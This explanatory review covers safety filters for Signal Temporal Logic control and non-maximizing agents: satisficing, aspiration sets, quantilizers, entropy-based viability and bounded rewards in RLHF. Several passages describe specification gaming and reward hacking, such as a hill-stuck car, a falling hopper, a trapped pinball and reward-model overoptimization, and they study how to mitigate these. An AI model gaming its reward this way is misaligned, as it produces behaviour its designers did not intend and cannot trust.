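A filter can check a learned policy's actions while the system runs. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) tested one on a simplified simulation of an F-16's engine. The specification required airspeed to stay within 5% of a target for the last 10 seconds of a 60-second run. They trained a throttle policy to follow the target smoothly, without using the STL score as a reward.

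The filter relies on conformal prediction, a way to bound a model's prediction errors without knowing their distribution. Beirami and Islam fitted a linear model that predicts airspeed one step ahead, measured its errors on separate runs, and set the bound at the size that 70% of those errors did not exceed. A new error stays within this bound with probability at least 70% if the new data are exchangeable with the old, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order.

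At each step the filter predicts the next 0.6 seconds for each throttle setting within reach and computes the smallest margin that the error bounds allow. If some settings keep this worst-case margin positive, it applies the most permissive of them, to restrict the policy as little as possible. Only if none does will it choose the setting with the largest margin. The filter therefore looks for a sufficient margin first and maximizes only in an emergency. (One equation in the paper has it maximize at every step, but the text and the pseudocode both give the threshold rule.)

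The study compares the policy alone, the policy with a simple limit on how fast the throttle can change, and the policy with the conformal filter. The tests added disturbances and tightened the specification at the same time. Each entry is based on 20 runs, with the mean margin in parentheses.

| Test | Allowed error and final period | Policy alone | Rate limit | Conformal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
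| No disturbance | 5%, 10 s | 100% (0.044) | 100% (0.044) | 100% (0.044) |
| Mild: slower throttle, slight sensor noise | 4%, 8 s | 100% (0.030) | 100% (0.032) | 100% (0.032) |
| Moderate: capped throttle, more delay or noise | 3%, 6 s | 90% (0.016) | 95% (0.021) | 100% (0.020) |
| Strong: different aerodynamics, capped throttle, more noise and delay, sudden change of target | 2%, 5 s | 60% (0.006) | 75% (0.017) | 95% (0.017) |

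In the strong test, the filter succeeded in 19 runs and the policy alone in 12. Equally reliable controllers would differ this much only about 2% of the time. The evidence that the filter is more reliable than the rate limit, which succeeded in 15 runs, is much weaker, because equally reliable controllers would differ at least that much about 18% of the time. The filter also made the aircraft slower to respond. When the target changed and there were no disturbances, airspeed settled in 6.3 seconds with the filter, 4.7 with the rate limit and 2.3 with the policy alone.

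Beirami and Islam attribute the equal mean margins in the strong test to different distributions, with fewer violations under the filter. The explanation is sound in principle, but one of the two means must be wrong. A run can't score above 0.02 when the allowed error is 2%, so a controller that succeeds in 75% of runs can average at most 0.015, which is less than its reported mean.

The 95% success rate is also an observation, not a guarantee. The error bound covers 70% of single-step predictions, so it guarantees little about six steps in a row. The calibration data came from undisturbed runs of the policy alone, while the tests changed the aircraft's behavior and the filter changed the actions. Both changes break exchangeability. Beirami and Islam mention that wider error bounds can allow for a limited change in the data, but they don't estimate the size of the change in their tests.

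### What the guarantees rest on

Planners that tighten predicates need the right disturbance model, and they are more sensitive to errors in it when the allowed risk is small. If the noise is normal and its standard deviation is twice what the designer assumed, a 10% risk becomes 26%, and a 1% risk becomes 12%. A condition in the room example that should fail once in 5,760 times would fail about once in 27. Safaoui and colleagues' formula protects against assuming the wrong distribution shape but not the wrong variance.

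Estimates from sampled runs need no such model, but the runs must come from the system the designer will use. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) gives conditions under which an estimate carries over from the system that produced the data to a different one. The conditions require a measure of how close the two systems are, which the designer may also have to estimate.

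All these methods take the specification as given, so they would certify the car that obeys its speed limit by never moving.

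## Satisficing, quantilizing and other agents that do not fully maximize

A controller with a risk limit still optimizes something, such as energy or path length, to the detriment of whatever the specification and the objective leave out. A designer can instead make the agent choose without seeking the extreme of any objective. Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in economics and psychology, argued in the 1950s that people with limited time and information satisfice, meaning they stop at the first option that reaches an aspiration level (a value they regard as good enough) rather than search for the best one.

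A required margin is an aspiration level for a robustness score. Researchers have built satisficing and related ideas into planners, reinforcement learners and language models, and tested them on games, simulated robots, random decision trees and text. None of these tests used an STL task, so any estimate of how the methods would handle a robustness score has to come from calculation.

### Stopping at good enough

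Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analyze a satisficing rule for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions that give a reward of 1 or 0 with unknown probabilities. For each action i, the agent records how many times it has tried the action, nᵢ, and the average reward so far, Eᵢ. Given an aspiration level R, it chooses the action with the highest nᵢ(Eᵢ − R).

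In their example, the agent has tried action 1 seven times with an average of 0.4, and action 2 twice with an average of 0.6.

| Aspiration level | Value of action 1 | Value of action 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0.7 | 7 × (0.4 − 0.7) = −2.1 | 2 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.2 | Action 2 |
| R = 0.3 | 7 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.7 | 2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.6 | Action 1 |

When every action falls short of the level, the rule favors actions that have been tried only a few times, because they may turn out better than they look. When two actions reach the level, it favors the one that has been tried more often, even if its average is lower, because an average from only a few tries is more likely to reflect luck.

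Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that if some action's true probability of reward exceeds R, the agent eventually chooses only such actions. The value of an inadequate action falls without limit if the agent keeps trying it, while the value of an adequate one rises without limit, so the agent can try inadequate actions only finitely many times. They also show that if R lies halfway between the best and second-best probabilities, the agent's total expected loss relative to always taking the best action stays below a constant. But then only one action is good enough, so satisficing amounts to maximizing. The argument also relies on approximations, which they check by simulation.

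A designer could treat each candidate controller as an action and give a reward of 1 whenever a run satisfies the specification. With R = 0.95, the agent would settle on controllers that satisfy the specification in more than 95% of runs, and it would have no reason to seek extra margin. If the reward were the margin itself, large margins in some runs could again outweigh failures in others. For example, suppose R = 0.1 and the agent chooses between two policies from earlier, the reliable one that always scores 0.2 and the unreliable one that scores either 5 or −1. If the agent tries each policy once and the unreliable one happens to succeed, the reliable policy has a value of 0.1 and the unreliable one has a value of 4.9, so the agent continues with the unreliable one.

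*Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi, 2024) extends the rule to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. The designer sets a target for the total reward of a run, and the agent explores less as its recent average approaches the target. In one test, a cart earned 1 point for each of up to 200 steps that it kept a pole balanced, and the target was 195. In another, the agent had to find the only one of 49 end points that gave a reward of 1, and the target was 1. When that end point was hard to reach, the agent averaged 0.8 after about 100,000 episodes, while a standard learner with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states needed about 200,000.

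These results are evidence that the agent learns faster, but they can't show whether it would stop well short of the maximum, because both targets were at or near the highest possible total. After reaching its target, the agent goes back to choosing the actions with the highest estimated value. With a robustness score as the reward, it would stop exploring once its margin was sufficient, but it would still prefer the largest margin it had found.

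### Planning to land in a set of outcomes

An agent can also aim for a range with an upper end. In Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, the designer chooses several measures of a run and a convex set of acceptable values for their expected totals, called the aspiration set. An example is to buy ten apples and oranges in total for at most one euro each. The planner has a model of the environment and works out which expected totals each action leaves achievable. It then passes the aspiration set down from step to step:

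1. In the current state, the agent picks several candidate actions. It gives each one a target set by shifting the current set until it fits within what is achievable after that action, and shrinking it if necessary.
2. It chooses probabilities for the candidates so that the average of their target sets lies inside the current set, and draws one action.
3. When it sees the next state, it shifts and, if necessary, shrinks the action's target set to fit what is achievable from there. It does this in such a way that the average over all possible next states stays inside the action's target set.
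4. It repeats these steps until the run ends.

Suppose the only measure is a robot's final margin, and its expected value should lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The robot can achieve expected margins from 1.2 to 2 on a cautious route and from −1 to −0.2 on a fast one. The agent shifts its target to 1.2–1.4 for the cautious route and to between −0.4 and −0.2 for the fast route. If it takes each route with probability ½, these targets average 0.4–0.6. Now suppose the cautious route leads to calm or windy weather with equal probability, and the achievable range is 1.6 to 2.4 in calm weather and 0.8 to 1.6 in wind. The agent then aims for 1.6–1.8 in calm weather and 0.8–1.0 in wind, which averages 1.2–1.4, its target for that route.

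If the model is correct and the aspiration set is achievable, the expected totals will lie in the set, but the totals of an individual run may not. In the example, half of all runs take the fast route, and all of those violate the specification if nothing on that route is random. An agent that maximized expected margin would take the cautious route every time.

A suitable choice of measure can prevent this. Dima and colleagues allow measures that equal 1 if a certain event has occurred by the end of the run and 0 otherwise. A designer could choose satisfaction of the specification as the event and require an expected value of at least 0.95, which limits the probability of violation to 5%. Requiring a value of 1 would reduce that probability to zero. Other measures could keep the expected margin between 0.2 and 0.5 and limit expected energy use. The planner's states would also have to record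 progress through the specification, as they do for a learner.

With d measures, the set of achievable totals can have a complicated shape, so the planner approximates it with a simplex, the d-dimensional equivalent of a triangle. Its d + 1 corners are the expected totals of d + 1 reference policies. If the aspiration set is also a simplex, the time to choose an action grows at most in proportion to d⁴ times the number of actions. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies. In random environments with two actions and two possible results per step, the number of attempts needed to find them grew roughly in proportion to d. These tests did not measure how well the agents behaved.

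The method leaves the agent some freedom in choosing its candidate actions. Dima and colleagues suggest using this freedom to favor actions that make the totals vary less, stay close to a default policy, or avoid states from which the agent could make its surroundings very unpredictable. Favoring low variance would help in the example with two routes. They advise against fully optimizing any of these criteria, since that could produce extreme behavior again, and recommend choosing at random with a bias toward safer actions.

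### When an extreme plan is also good enough

An aspiration level determines which plans are acceptable, but not which of them the agent will choose. In the corridor example, a required margin of 0.5 m allows both the long path down the center and the shorter path near the inner wall. A plan could also reach the required margin by doing something the specification does not mention, such as forcing other robots out of the way. *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a general version of this objection, which is that a satisficing agent might build a maximizer to do its work because maximizing is a very effective way to reach a set level.

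One reply is to set upper limits as well, as an aspiration set can, but these exclude only plans that are extreme in a measured quantity. Another is to minimize a cost function among the acceptable plans, but then the agent may exploit whatever the function omits. Dima and colleagues point out that an action chosen at random from the adequate ones is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. That holds only if most adequate actions are harmless, which they may not be when the specification is very demanding.

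### Choosing among a trusted source's plans

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer chooses at random among plans from a source that the designer trusts, such as recordings of human drivers. It ranks the source's plans by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of these at random, with the same relative probabilities as in the source. With q = 1 it imitates the source, and as q approaches 0 it picks the source's highest-scoring plan. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the method and Taylor's proofs.

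Let D(a) be the probability that the source produces plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer discards some plans and divides the probabilities of the others by q, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be a hidden cost that the score does not measure. Then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a),

so the expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the source. With q = 0.1, it is at most ten times as high.

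Suppose the source has 100 equally likely plans, one of which does 100 units of hidden harm and the others none. A plan drawn from the source does 1 unit of harm on average. If the harmful plan ranks among the top ten, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it one time in ten, for an average harm of 10. If it ranks first, a maximizer always picks it and the harm is 100.

Taylor also proved that no other method with the same worst-case limit on hidden cost achieves a higher expected score. In the worst case, the whole hidden cost falls on the plan whose probability the method has increased the most. The quantilizer keeps only the highest-scoring plans and increases the probability of each by about the same factor. A method that sometimes chooses a plan outside the source has no limit on its hidden cost.

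The simple bound fails if plans can also have hidden benefits. Suppose another of the 100 plans has a hidden benefit of 100, so the source's average net hidden harm is zero. If only the harmful plan ranks in the top ten, the quantilizer's average net hidden harm is still 10. Carey gives a weaker bound for when hidden benefits have an upper limit. If neither harms nor benefits have a limit, only exact imitation of the source has a guarantee.

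Quantilizing also addresses the objection about building a maximizer. If the trusted source would hand the task to a maximizer one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most one time in 100,000.

For an STL task, the designer could rank plans by whether they satisfy the specification. If a fraction s of the source's plans satisfy it, the quantilizer satisfies it with probability s/q when q is larger than s, and 100% otherwise.

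| Share of trusted plans that satisfy the specification | Satisfaction probability with q = 0.1 | Largest q that ensures satisfaction | Limit on hidden cost at that q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 0.2 | 5 times the source's |
| 5% | 50% | 0.05 | 20 times |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.001 | 1,000 times |

With q equal to s, the quantilizer picks the satisfying plans in the same proportions as the source does, so it doesn't favor large margins. Ranking by the robustness score with a smaller q would favor them, more strongly as q shrinks. If the score were capped, this preference would stop growing once all the selected plans reached the cap.

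As q shrinks, the agent also has to draw more plans, about 1/q for each one it uses. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about using a language model trained on human text as the source of plans, argues that this is a lot of sampling for a small gain in ability. It adds that any further gain weakens the safety guarantee, and that such a model may not be a trustworthy source to begin with.

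The bound applies to whole plans. If an agent instead quantilizes each of 15 steps separately with q = 0.1, some sequence of actions could become up to 10¹⁵ times as likely as in the source, which makes the bound useless. MIRI's post also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to decisions over many steps, assuming that costs at different steps are independent, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

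Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks in which the reward differed from the true goal. Maximizing agents earned high rewards but did badly at the true goal in all three. A car between two hills earned reward for being far to the right instead of for finishing quickly, so it stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing. A one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward instead of for hopping forward without falling, and it fell over. In a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want but the score did not penalize.

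The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on every task, but they beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations on only one. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation with the hopping robot, while quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The trained quantilizers only approximated the ideal ones because they were neural networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations. The experiment therefore supports quantilizing over maximizing a faulty reward, but gives little reason to prefer quantilizing to imitating good demonstrations.

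### Distance from keeping options open

An agent can also keep away from danger without a trusted source or a reward for margin. In *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025), the agent must avoid a set of failure states, and it maximizes its reward plus α times the entropy of its policy. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available actions, and α, called the temperature, sets how much entropy counts relative to reward.

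A safe agent can randomize only over actions that still let it avoid failure, so with m such actions its entropy is at most ln m. In the paper's grid world, the agent usually has four safe moves but only three beside a cliff, so the limit drops from ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The agent therefore loses up to 0.29α per step there, where α is the temperature. Squares one step further away are also slightly less attractive because one of their moves leads to the edge, and the effect fades with distance. At higher temperatures, the agent takes a wider and slower path around the cliff.

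The robot that has to cover at least 10 m in five moves shows how this could work with a deadline. Suppose each move is 0, 1, 2 or 3 m, and a move is safe if the robot can still reach 10 m in time afterwards. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of moves, 222 reach 10 m. An agent that maximizes total entropy alone makes each of these 222 equally likely. Of these, 106 begin with a move of 3 m (48%) and 15 begin with a move of 0 m (7%), so the robot tends to get ahead of schedule even though nothing rewards it for margin. Once it has covered 10 m, every move is safe and it has no reason to prefer long ones, whereas an agent that maximized margin would go on to 15 m.

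The random choices use up some of this room, and in 101 of the 222 sequences the robot covers exactly 10 m. Massiani and colleagues therefore train a random policy but deploy its mode, which always takes the most likely action. Here, the mode covers 9 m in the first three moves and at least 1 m in the fourth, so it finishes one move early.

Entropy avoids one problem with robustness scores because it does not depend on the units of the predicates, but it is affected by how the designer divides up the actions. If the robot could choose among many slightly different short moves but only one long move, short moves would become more attractive.

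A learner doesn't know in advance which actions are safe, so Massiani and colleagues replace the ban on failure with a penalty. They prove that a large enough penalty makes the probability of each unsafe action as small as the designer likes, though never zero. With a large enough penalty, the mode of the policy is completely safe without disturbances. Higher temperatures require larger penalties, because otherwise the agent accepts some risk of failure to gain entropy.

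They tested the effect on a pendulum and a simulated hopping robot. The pendulum started upright and earned more reward the closer it came to 40 degrees, an angle its motor was too weak to hold. It failed if it passed 90 degrees. The agents trained without noise, and the tests added random errors to their actions. The pendulum's control input ranged from −2 to 2 and the hopper's from −1 to 1. The table gives the share of runs without a failure, averaged over 25 trained agents for each temperature.

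| Temperature | Pendulum, errors up to 1 | Pendulum, errors up to 2 | Hopper, no errors | Hopper, errors up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% |

Higher temperatures made both systems far more robust, up to a point. They also lowered the reward, because the pendulum stayed closer to upright and the hopper moved more slowly. At high temperatures some hoppers learned to stand still, and the table counts these runs as successes because the hoppers never fell. The same runs would violate an STL specification that required the hopper to reach a place by a deadline. During training, the designer would also have to treat a missed deadline as a failure, or doing nothing could again be the safest behavior for the agent.

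### Bounded rewards and thresholds in language models

Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to raise its score. If this optimization goes far enough, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to limit this and proposes replacing the score r with sigmoid(r − r₀), where r₀ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The sigmoid function rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest in the middle, so the model learns quickly at first and gains little from very high scores.

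They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with several versions of the reward. Another language model then compared the trained model's responses with those from before reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, corrected for response length.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
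| Rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The clipped reward probably failed because its upper limit was not fixed. As the model's scores rose, the running average rose with them, so there was always a reason to pursue a higher score. In a separate test, fixed ceilings on the reward reduced the problem. Restraint may only partly explain the sigmoid's success. Fu and colleagues argue that bounded rewards also make it easier for the learning algorithm to estimate future rewards, and the sigmoid helped less with an algorithm that does not need such estimates.

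A designer could not use this method unchanged for a robustness score. If the reference is the car's early attempt that scored −15, the later attempt at −5 gets 0.99995 out of 1, so the car would gain almost nothing by covering the last 5 m and meeting the requirement. A sigmoid centered near zero would be as flat as tanh for the early attempts, so the center would have to start low and move up during training.

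Thresholds can also constrain a trained model as it generates text. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), which cites Simon, proposes to maximize one score, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds. At each step, the method samples possible next words, predicts how each would affect the final scores, and shifts the probabilities toward words that improve helpfulness or help to meet a threshold. The weight on each threshold works like the multiplier in Lagrangian relaxation, but the method estimates it with a formula at every word instead of adjusting it over many rounds of training.

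To show that meeting a threshold can be enough, the paper scored a 7-billion-parameter model's responses for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses scoring at least −12 to be harmless. With a threshold on harmlessness, the method beat an earlier one that maximizes a weighted sum of scores by 22.3% on the share of responses GPT-4 rated at least as helpful as the alternative.

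The method satisfices only on the secondary scores. It still maximizes helpfulness, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, so it resembles a planner that minimizes an objective function subject to a required margin. Its thresholds apply to expected scores, so, like a limit on the average margin, they allow some responses to score below −12 if others score well above it.
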